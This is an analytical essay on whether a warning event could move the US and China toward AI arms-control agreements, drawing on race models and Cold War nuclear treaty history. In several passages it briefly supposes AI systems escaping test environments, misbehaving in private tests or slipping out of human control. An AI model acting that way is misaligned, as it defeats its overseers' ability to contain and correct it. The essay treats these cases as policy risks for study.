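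An event can also make the two governments more afraid of each other, rather than of a danger they share. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how warnings about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, differ from warnings about geopolitical instability. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* suggests an answer. In its models of the race, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes rivalry worse, while misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems could create conditions for cooperation. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, notes that arms control has mostly dealt with threats between states, whereas AI also brings threats from non-state groups and from the systems themselves.

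Loss of control and misuse by third parties are dangers from the technology that threaten both countries, though not always equally, and each country becomes safer if the other is careful. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that the main threat to national security is the misuse of AGI by individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. An American government that feared this would want Chinese developers to have good safeguards, and a Chinese government that feared it would want the same of American developers.

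Danger from the rival has the opposite effect, because each side becomes safer by getting ahead. Jervis quotes a supporter of the American hydrogen bomb who thought that if the Russians got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive coming second. Both camps feared the weapon, but they disagreed about whether a Soviet lead would be decisive.

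In the invented numbers above, the 20 per cent tipping point assumes that coming second is worth 20. Suppose an event persuades both governments that even a small lead could give the winner lasting control over the loser, so that coming second is worth minus 60. The tipping point then doubles to 40 per cent. Evidence that raises the two governments' estimates of the risk of catastrophe to 39 and 20 per cent would previously have made both ready for limits. Now both keep racing, because their fear of each other has moved the tipping point above both estimates.

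The fear can have this effect even if it is mistaken. Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent, since the attacker could not test such a complicated strike in advance and the defender would have many ways to spoil it. If he is right, a small lead in AI is less decisive than many people assume. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Miles Brundage warns that a state which thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel it must strike first. Most shocks will involve some of both dangers. A model that finds weaknesses in the world's software could help criminals anywhere, as well as the government of the country that built it.

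Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a purely shared danger would not slow the race. If an uncontrollable AI would ruin everyone, a country that waited would suffer as much as the one that built it, so the cost of a catastrophe does not affect the choice between going first and coming second. Suppose a system costs 8 to build and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. Going first is then better than coming second for any prize above 10, however costly a catastrophe would be. Yet if a catastrophe would cost 100, building the system has a positive expected value only when the prize is above 35. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

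Tan and Abraham's group reach different conclusions because they assume different things about the rival. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and the rival will go ahead regardless. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the danger also makes no difference to a country that expects its rival to accelerate, but it does matter to one that expects its rival to hold back too. So the cancellation is a good argument against relying on fear alone, but a weaker one against combining fear with checks. Tan accepts part of this, writing that a leading country with reliable evidence that its rival was far behind could put safety first. He adds that a country that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

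Tan also explains how fear of AI can become a reason to race. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70. If a catastrophe would cost 100, that difference adds 20 to the value of winning the race. If it would cost 500, the difference adds 100. A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's could therefore speed up because it had become more worried. Bessent uses similar reasoning when he claims that American laboratories should protect the world from dangerous Chinese models by staying ahead.

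### How the leader and the follower read the same event

Most of the alarming events so far have happened at American companies. The US government can question the engineers and ask for the records, while Beijing sees mainly what the companies publish and has to ask why they published it. If Washington would warn about AI whether or not the danger was real, because a limit would preserve its lead, an American warning is weak evidence. Suppose the government that starts at 2 per cent thinks its rival is only twice as likely to report an incident if the danger is real as if it is not. Its estimate rises to just under 4 per cent. Results from China's own laboratories would probably persuade Beijing more, even if they were less dramatic.

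A new American model also affects how China sees its position in the race. Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some had said they might never catch up with their American competitors. A government that hears this from its own experts could accept a limit on both sides as better than falling further behind, or reject it as an attempt to keep the country behind. The same event gives some support to both views.

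An agreement is harder for the leader, which has more to give up. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI because they saw a winner-takes-all race. His colleague Scott Kennedy said the Chinese see several races, including one to spread AI through manufacturing and the rest of the economy. If Beijing believes this, coming second in AGI should seem less disastrous there than in Washington, and China's tipping point should be lower. But Beijing may also see less reason to act, since in its view the Americans are creating the danger and could stop by themselves.

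*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an agreement much weaker than a cap, under which each side would warn the other of large training runs. Daley thinks such an agreement is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last. A leader that expected its lead to become decisive would have no reason to join, because giving warning would weaken its advantage, though the follower might welcome the agreement. A shock that makes AI look more powerful could therefore make China more willing to reach an agreement and the United States less willing.

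*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states willing to negotiate would probably share a strong belief in the risks, and cites a 2023 public statement signed by leading AI figures from both countries. The signatures are evidence of agreement among experts, but weaker evidence about the two governments, which have to weigh the same danger against losing the race.

### Policy windows at home

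The political scientist John Kingdon, in a 1984 study of how policy changes in Washington, argued that major change happens when officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal is available, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. It usually closes quickly, and the people who use it have often spent years preparing a proposal and waiting for a problem to attach it to.

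Shocks mostly draw attention to a problem rather than produce new solutions. Thomas Birkland, who studied the political effects of disasters, used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, uncommon event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He argued that such events help groups that already wanted change. For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed a law within 17 months of the spill, drawing on existing proposals.

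*Warning shots for AI existential risk* uses similar tests. An effective warning has to come in time and make a strong impression, and it should be sudden and unexpected, because people get used to gradual change. One speaker at a panel described in IAPP's *AI risks are here* said that the biggest event does not always lead to new regulation, and that timing, public pressure and media reaction also matter.

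The American response to Mythos shows how quickly a government's interest in AI oversight can grow and then start to weaken. In early May, about four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, news broke that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to develop oversight of new models, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models before release. But on 21 May, a week after the Beijing summit, Trump postponed signing an order on the cyber threats from advanced models. FGS Global reported that he was worried about anything that might "get in the way" of the American lead over China. Concern about China had delayed an order that was expected only to encourage voluntary reviews and would have required nothing of China.

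American policy swung again in June, when the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the confusion this caused, since the order also cut off close allies that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. When the Commerce Department relaxed the controls, it reserved the right to restore them but did not say under what conditions it would, according to Spencer Fane, an American law firm. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt whether any American position would last until the two sides signed an agreement.

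Jervis makes the same point about states in general: leaders cannot bind their successors and can change their own minds. Chinese policy is less exposed to elections, but outsiders know much less about how Beijing debates AI, so they may notice an opportunity for agreement there only after it has passed.

An agreement also requires both governments to be ready for limits at the same time. Suppose each were ready during six months of any two years, independently of the other. On average, both would be ready at once for about six weeks in those two years. A shock that alarms both governments helps partly because it makes these periods coincide. Even then, the overlap could be short compared with the time diplomacy ordinarily takes. Sullivan writes that even the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate.

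### Whether a warning event would be enough

Many proposals for AI agreements rely on an event that makes governments see AI as more dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes several imagined futures, including one in which the international community manages to shut down a dangerous AI system and delete every copy. Governments recognise the incident as an early sign of much larger problems and agree to restrict the size of new training runs, with verification that both sides comply. It would be hard to explain why governments would accept such limits without some event to persuade them. The scenario is plausible, but each part of it could go wrong.

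The event may stay hidden. A company that catches a model misbehaving in a private test has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an army has stronger reasons for secrecy. Even public signs may go unheeded if nobody puts them together. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), a former counterterrorism official identifies this as a common failure before disasters. *Q&A*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, presents a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers. That would help within one country, but it would not oblige Washington or Beijing to tell the other about those signs.

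Governments may also blame each other. The COVID-19 pandemic harmed both countries, and they spent much of it arguing over where the virus came from. An AI incident could be harder to trace than a virus, because investigators would have to establish whether a model acted on its own or on someone's orders, and the evidence might be in the files of a company that did not want to share it. If the event were a cyberattack, each government would have to consider whether its own intelligence agencies or the other's were responsible.

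Officials may also decide that they have found the fault and fixed it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the United States improved operator training and emergency planning, but no treaty followed, because the fault seemed to be an American one that the country could fix itself. A company whose model escapes from a test environment will explain how it has repaired the environment. The explanation may well be true, and it will make the incident weaker evidence about AI in general. In the earlier example, a government that thought the incident six times as likely if the danger is real would put the probability of that danger at 24 per cent. If the explanation persuaded it that the incident was only twice as likely, it would put the probability at 10 per cent.

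Chernobyl is the most encouraging precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and within five months states had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and the other on providing assistance. Radioactive fallout had crossed borders, and its source was beyond dispute. The IAEA already had the experts and the standing to draft treaties that both Cold War blocs would accept. But neither convention limited anyone's reactors. The closest equivalent in AI is the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September. If this precedent holds, another serious incident might well get the channel working, but a cap would require much more of both governments.

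The last possibility is that a convincing event comes too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a convincing event as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development, and adds that the point of no return could pass before anyone notices. An event that frightening would probably involve a very capable system, and by then other developers might be only months from building their own. A weaker event would leave more time but persuade fewer people. If the US and China wait for a shock, they are counting on one that is bad enough to convince both governments and early enough to act on, and such an event may never happen.

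## How fast positions moved in earlier arms-control talks

Governments have occasionally reached agreement within months of an alarming event. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a ban on most nuclear tests nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and states adopted rules for reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. Neither agreement provided for inspections. American inspectors first entered Soviet missile bases in 1988, under a treaty that resulted more from a change of leader in Moscow than from any single event. Several other alarming events ended negotiations or failed to advance them.

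### The test ban before the Cuban crisis

The first serious attempt at a test ban began with verification. From 1 July to 21 August 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss how to detect secret nuclear tests. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, describes the meeting as in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The scientists recommended about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of underground events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (5,000 tonnes of TNT). Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, Soviet scientists expected 20 such cases a year and the Americans expected 100. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, called effective supervision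 of a ban "technically possible". He offered to stop testing for a year, and negotiations opened on 31 October.

The scientists had based their conclusions about underground tests on a single nuclear explosion in Nevada. In January 1959 the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that newer tests had given worse results, and the proposed network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. A US Air Force seismologist then testified that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like a five-kiloton explosion. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its seismic signal 300 times weaker. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a ban would spend money working out how to evade one.

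The Air Force estimate was badly wrong. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the number of such earthquakes was close to zero, but negotiators in 1959 had no way to know that.

Even so, the two sides came close to a deal in the spring of 1960. They agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), that left only the number of inspections and the length of the suspension for the leaders to settle at their Paris summit in May. Moscow already suspected that inspectors would be spies. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed, ending the negotiation.

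The Soviet position then hardened. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that Moscow offered three inspections a year in August 1960, while the United States asked for 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961. By then both countries had resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin.

### Three inspections or seven

The Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962. On 19 December, 52 days later, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. Kennedy (1963) welcomed the change in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. A note published with the letter quotes Khrushchev's view that with Cuba settled they could solve "a far simpler question". The crisis evidently helped, but Khrushchev was only returning to an offer he had made in 1960 and later withdrawn.

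Khrushchev thought he was meeting an American offer because he believed the US negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet official that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The two men had talked informally without an interpreter, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department guide to the official papers. Washington had previously asked for 12 to 20 inspections, and in February 1963 it lowered that to seven. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work, so the true gap may have been only two inspections a year.

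A simple calculation suggests how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. American officials expected 10 to 15 seismic events a year in the Soviet Union, equivalent to about 20 kilotons or more, that instruments could not identify. Suppose there were 12, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 25 per cent chance of reaching the test site, and seven would have a 58 per cent chance. If three of the 12 were secret tests, three inspections would have a 62 per cent chance of reaching at least one. A country developing a new weapon would usually need several tests, so three inspections might have deterred more cheating than the American negotiators acknowledged. But a country could hide smaller explosions among many more earthquakes, and inspectors who reached the right place might still find nothing.

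The two sides were also arguing about sealed, unmanned seismic stations, known as black boxes, on Soviet territory. The Americans thought seven stations might be enough, and the Soviets would accept only three, which happened to be the same numbers as in the dispute over inspections. Kennedy also objected to the sites, because the three that Khrushchev had suggested were outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there would have picked up more events but would have been less useful for ruling out earthquakes, which the Americans needed to do in order to ask for fewer inspections.

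More inspections would not necessarily have produced a treaty. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban even if the two leaders had agreed on a number of inspections. Khrushchev also had a reason for keeping inspectors out that better seismology could not have removed. He admitted in his memoirs that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

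### What the two sides signed in 1963

The hotline came first. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963, almost eight months after the crisis ended, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up a direct teletype link, with an annex that specified the circuits and equipment. The link was working by 30 August, ten weeks later. Washington and Beijing were still setting up their AI incident channel almost seven weeks after agreeing to it, which is not slow by comparison, although the engineers in 1963 had a signed specification to work from.

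The test ban followed quickly. In April the United States and Britain proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev later accepted, and Kennedy announced the meeting in a conciliatory speech on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests, and he no longer asked for a moratorium on them. When talks opened on 15 July, he ruled out all inspections, including the two or three he had offered in December. The negotiators gave up on a complete ban and initialled a partial one ten days later. The three governments signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

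The negotiators could move so fast partly because they already had a draft. The United States and Britain had proposed a partial ban on 27 August 1962, two months before the crisis, and Moscow had rejected it. The main changes in July 1963 came from a trade in which the Americans dropped a clause allowing peaceful explosions and the Soviets accepted one allowing withdrawal. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. Each side could use its own instruments to detect tests in the air, under water and in space well enough to satisfy both, and the treaty did not mention verification.

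The crisis was probably only part of the reason. Khrushchev rejected a partial ban until the late spring of 1963, more than six months after the crisis. By July his quarrel with China had become much worse, and the American envoy, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty that would isolate Beijing. Kennedy hoped a ban would discourage China and other countries from building a bomb. The public had feared radioactive fallout for years, and the large test series of 1961 and 1962 had increased that fear. Several of these pressures would have existed without the crisis, although it seems to have made both leaders more willing to act on them.

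The partial ban did little to slow the arms race. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Some of these tests breached the treaty by leaking radioactive gas across borders, but both superpowers kept their complaints quiet, according to the National Security Archive (2013). By the late 1960s, seismology had improved to the standard the Americans had wanted in 1963, according to Richards and Zavales. But political conditions had been most favourable about five years earlier, and states did not agree on a complete ban until 1996.

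### Moscow accepts inspectors

Twenty years after the Cuban missile crisis, another dangerous period had almost the opposite effect and stopped most East-West arms control talks. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner. In November a NATO exercise put part of the Soviet military on alert, and NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe. Soviet delegates walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles, and the talks on long-range missiles and conventional forces stopped too. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* shows that the only East-West arms control forum to survive was a planned 35-nation conference on military confidence in Europe, which opened in Stockholm in January 1984.

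The conference gave the foreign ministers a reason to meet, but the talks remained largely stuck for two years. NATO asked for advance notice of military exercises, along with observers and inspections. The Soviet side wanted general pledges, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader on 11 March 1985. On 15 January 1986, he set aside a Soviet demand at the Stockholm Conference to include naval activity, which the West had strongly opposed (Los Angeles Times, 1986). In August, the Soviet ambassador told the conference that his country could agree to inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks*. Ten days later, Moscow took the unusual step of sending the chief of its general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, to say so himself. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) is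 dated 19 September, 18 months after Gorbachev took office.

The Stockholm inspections were modest. No country had to accept more than three a year, the same number Khrushchev had offered, and inspectors could look at troops and exercises but not weapons factories. Reagan welcomed the Soviet Union's first agreement to inspections of military activities on its territory, but said an agreement to reduce forces would need very different provisions (Reagan Library, 1986). An American team carried out the first inspection, of an exercise near Minsk, in August 1987.

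A stronger agreement took another 15 months. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed on deep cuts in intermediate-range missiles, but Gorbachev also insisted on limits to Reagan's planned missile defences. He dropped that condition in February 1987. Within a week, the United States presented a draft treaty with detailed verification rules, and the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December. It eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Carnegie Endowment article (2007) aptly describes the treaty's 13-year inspection system as unparalleled in its intrusiveness, and stresses how much pressure public anger about nuclear weapons had put on the negotiators.

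The Pentagon then had to create an inspection service, which started with about 40 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and the first inspections began 30 days later, almost seven months after the signing. The Americans and Soviets carried out more than 230 inspections in the first year. The Soviets destroyed the last of their 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

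### Why the Soviet position changed

Leadership best explains when the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors. Soviet governments had resisted them for four decades and accepted them within 18 months of Gorbachev's arrival. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) gives most of the credit to Gorbachev, his inexperienced foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the ambassador in Stockholm. Together they overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. But not all of the military opposed arms control. Akhromeyev and a small group of officers had drafted the plan for abolishing nuclear weapons that Gorbachev announced in January 1986.

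Gorbachev had a strong economic motive to reach an agreement. Growth had been slowing for years, the armed forces took a large share of output, and the price of oil, a vital export, roughly halved in early 1986. But the economy had also been weak in 1983, when Soviet delegates walked out of negotiations. Economic trouble made an agreement more valuable to Moscow, but it was not enough to predict when or on what terms Moscow would accept one.

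Fear of war is a weaker explanation for the change on inspections. The most frightening months came more than a year before Gorbachev took power, and they led to renewed contact between ministers but no Soviet concession on verification. Fear may still have had a slower effect, by convincing people such as Gorbachev that the confrontation had to end. It also influenced Western governments. Britain and France both decided in September 1983 to deepen contacts with Moscow, and in January 1984 Reagan publicly called for a better working relationship.

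Chernobyl could not have started the change, because Gorbachev had accepted on-site inspection in principle in January 1986, more than three months before the reactor exploded on 26 April. Hotta concludes that the accident was not the decisive impetus for the Stockholm agreement. It may have helped Gorbachev against officials who wanted to preserve secrecy, since secrecy had just badly embarrassed the country, but that effect is hard to separate from everything else he was doing.

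If this account is right, a shock is less useful when the leader in office firmly opposes inspections. Governments can prepare for that leader to be replaced or to change their mind, but they cannot control when either happens.

### Washington's own demands

After Moscow accepted inspections, Washington asked for fewer. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987) reports that Gorbachev agreed on 22 July 1987 to eliminate the missiles worldwide. About five weeks later, American negotiators withdrew a proposal to station inspectors permanently at missile factories and asked for far fewer visits elsewhere. *Time* called this a "retreat on verification".

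The State Department denied any retreat. Its spokeswoman said, correctly, that inspectors could police a complete ban more easily than the earlier plan, which would have let each side keep 100 warheads, because any missile they found would be a violation. But *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported other officials as saying that the change also removed provisions the Soviets could have used to spy. European countries with American missiles on their territory were asking questions too. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wanted a verifiable treaty that would not help the Soviets acquire American technology.

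The final treaty suggests that both explanations were partly right. The August plan still allowed surprise inspections of places where one side suspected a violation, but the treaty did not. Such inspections were still needed under a complete ban, because secret missiles could be anywhere. An American inspection official told a meeting of the National Academies that he could visit only the 133 sites and activities listed with the treaty, and that it was in no sense an "anyplace, anytime" system. Factory monitoring, however, returned at one plant in each country, because the Soviet Union was still building a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one.

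Positions on chemical weapons inspections shifted in a similar way. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anywhere at short notice, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987. By 1991 the United States was asking for weaker rules that would protect its own sensitive sites. Resistance to inspections was not limited to the superpowers. Lundin, a Swedish diplomat, writes that the armed forces of several countries strongly resisted the inspections agreed in Stockholm.

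Demanding strict inspection carries little risk when the other side is certain to refuse. In the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, one commentator argued in 1988 that politicians had included so many inspections in the INF Treaty partly because they had spent years persuading the public that earlier treaties could not be verified. If Beijing agreed to open its data centres to inspectors in return for visits to American ones, Washington might discover that it had never decided how much access it could tolerate.

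### Reporting accidents after Chernobyl

The Soviet government acknowledged the Chernobyl accident on 28 April 1986, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Experts negotiated the text of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August. States adopted it on 26 September, five months after the accident, and it took effect a month later. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985, so the experts had existing material to work from.

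The convention addresses several problems that the AI incident channel has not yet settled publicly. It applies to accidents that release radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must immediately report its time, place and nature, then add technical details as they become available. Accidents involving nuclear weapons are exempt, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them voluntarily. Washington and Beijing might find it easier to agree on voluntary reports of military AI incidents than to argue about making them compulsory.

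The duty to report still depends on the honesty of the country concerned. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied any accident at its nuclear plant there, and the convention gave no other state the right to inspect it. Other governments at least knew from the cloud that something had happened, whereas an AI company could suffer a serious loss of control without leaving any trace that a foreign government could measure.

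### Shocks that failed to produce agreement

On 14 June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations to control nuclear weapons. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The experts behind the plan had concluded that inspectors alone could not stop governments from diverting material from plants they owned. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the system came into operation, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

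Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy those they had within three months, and then discuss controls. Moscow suspected that the American plan would stop the Soviet nuclear programme while the United States kept its monopoly during the transition. Washington would not disarm in exchange for a promise alone. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

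In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union both knew how destructive atomic bombs were, but they disagreed about who should give something up first. Their interests on that question were opposed because only the United States had the bomb. Verification was also years away, since the proposed international authority would have had to hire staff and take over mines and factories around the world. A future AI shock could leave Washington and Beijing in much the same position, with Washington asking for inspections before it slows down and Beijing asking Washington to slow down first.

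SALT II failed because of an event unrelated to the weapons it covered, even though its verification was largely in place. Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, on 18 June 1979 after almost seven years of negotiation. Each side would check the other with satellites and electronic intelligence. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December, and about ten days later, on 3 January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. The treaty never entered into force.

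The SALT II treaty was already in some trouble before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had approved it by only nine votes to six, and critics doubted that the United States could monitor Soviet missile tests after losing two listening stations in the Iranian revolution. The Senate might have rejected the treaty even without the invasion. The two governments still largely kept to its limits until 1986, although the United States never ratified it. Both had already planned their forces around the treaty and could monitor the other's missiles without permission.

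The Biological Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had secretly violated it, one of the worst known breaches of any arms control treaty. States began negotiating a verification protocol in January 1995. By March 2001 the chairman had a complete draft of about 200 pages that provided for declarations, routine visits and investigations. On 25 July that year the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets.

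That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The attack did not revive the protocol, and in December Washington proposed ending the group's mandate altogether. The attack made biological weapons seem more dangerous but did not change the American view that inspections would not help. It also made biodefence research more valuable and harder to open to foreigners. Daley also mentions disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. China, Iran and other countries objected to Western controls on equipment that their industries wanted, much as Beijing now objects to American controls on chips.

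### Technical work before the politics

The negotiators of 1958 had seven weeks of scientific work to draw on, while those who finally agreed on a complete test ban had 20 years of it. In 1976 a UN disarmament forum in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with seismologists from East and West, to work out how countries could share earthquake data and detect explosions. The group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, which probably helped it keep going when governments weren't ready for one. It ran worldwide trials of data exchange in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995, each closer to a working monitoring system.

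Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994, and the treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Parts of the monitoring network had been running since 1995. The design used 170 seismic stations, which happens to match the number discussed in Geneva before 1963, but only 50 of them send data continuously. Richards and Zavales expected those 50 to perform significantly better than scientists in 1960 had expected of all 170. China took part in the negotiations, conducted its last nuclear test in July 1996 and signed in September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it has not entered into force. Shared technical work shortened the negotiation by removing many disputes about measurement, but it did not make governments willing to be bound by the treaty.

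The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a narrower disagreement. In 1974 the superpowers had agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified the treaty and suspected the Soviet Union of breaking it. The size of a distant explosion is hard to judge because rock at the Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than rock in Nevada. By the formulas Richards and Zavales quote, a permitted 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would produce a signal like that of a 470-kiloton test in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would wrongly conclude that the test was far over the limit.

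On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Both teams put cables in holes near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed them. This gave an estimate of the yield that depended much less on distant seismic signals, and the teams compared it with the seismic readings. The two governments signed new verification rules on 1 June 1990, less than 21 months after the second test, and ratified the 1974 treaty that year.

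Unofficial scientists had opened the way for monitoring on Soviet territory. In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Soviet test site, and the first were working in July. They measured little of military importance, because the Soviet Union was not testing at the time, but they showed that foreign scientists could operate equipment there without badly damaging Soviet secrecy.

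In an equivalent for AI, engineers from both sides could monitor an ordinary training run in each country with the same equipment, then compare their estimates of how much compute each run had used. The American and Soviet experts could measure rock together, so they did not have to trust each other's claims about it. Comparable work on chips could prevent the kind of measurement error that damaged the 1959 talks, though it would not make Beijing or Washington accept a cap.

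### How far to trust the comparison

These cases are too few for reliable averages. The best-known ones are famous partly because they ended in agreement, and frightening events that changed nothing are easier to overlook. Gorbachev was responsible for most of the successes in the 1980s, so the successful cases are not independent. Nearly all the cases involve the same two rivals, who had large nuclear arsenals and, for much of the period, rough parity. China was not a party to the 1963 test ban, which it saw as directed against it, or to SALT II or the INF Treaty. Nuclear weapons also changed slowly enough that a verification rule drafted in 1985 still fitted the missiles of 1987, whereas two years of progress in frontier AI can make a rule about training obsolete.

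The elapsed times depend heavily on the starting point. The test ban took nine months from the end of the Cuban crisis but almost five years from the start of formal talks. For the agreements that Gorbachev made possible, the times in the table start when he came to power, because no single shock explains those agreements. For the two later testing agreements, the times start from the technical exercise or negotiation that led to each one.

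| Case | Starting point | Result | Elapsed time | Verification at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Hiroshima, August 1945 | UN vote in December 1946, no agreement | 17 months | Proposed authority did not exist |
| First test-ban deal | U-2 shot down, May 1960 | Summit collapsed | About 2 weeks | Number of inspections still in dispute |
| Hotline | End of Cuban crisis, October 1962 | Signed June 1963 | Almost 8 months | None needed |
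| Partial test ban | End of Cuban crisis, October 1962 | Signed August 1963 | 9 months | Each side's own instruments, no inspections |
| SALT II | Invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | Senate vote postponed | About 10 days | Satellites and other intelligence already in use |
| Stockholm agreement | Gorbachev takes office, March 1985 | Agreed September 1986 | 18 months | Up to three inspections a year, starting in 1987 |
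| Accident notification | Chernobyl, April 1986 | Adopted September 1986 | 5 months | None, but neighbours could detect fallout |
| INF Treaty | Gorbachev takes office, March 1985 | Signed December 1987 | 33 months | Rules agreed, first inspections almost 7 months later |
| Rules for the 150-kiloton limit | Joint experiment, September 1988 | Signed June 1990 | Less than 21 months | Methods tested at both sites |
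| Biological weapons protocol | Talks begin, January 1995 | Rejected July 2001 | 6½ years | Draft rules, no inspectorate |
| Complete test ban | Talks begin, January 1994 | Opened for signature September 1996 | 32 months | Network partly running after 20 years of preparation |

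## What an AI agreement could commit the two sides to

Negotiators reached the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty by leaving out underground tests, which they could not agree on how to verify. The United States and China could likewise leave out of an AI agreement whatever they cannot agree on how to verify. The least demanding agreement would require each government to warn the other of serious AI incidents, and the most demanding would stop both from training stronger models.

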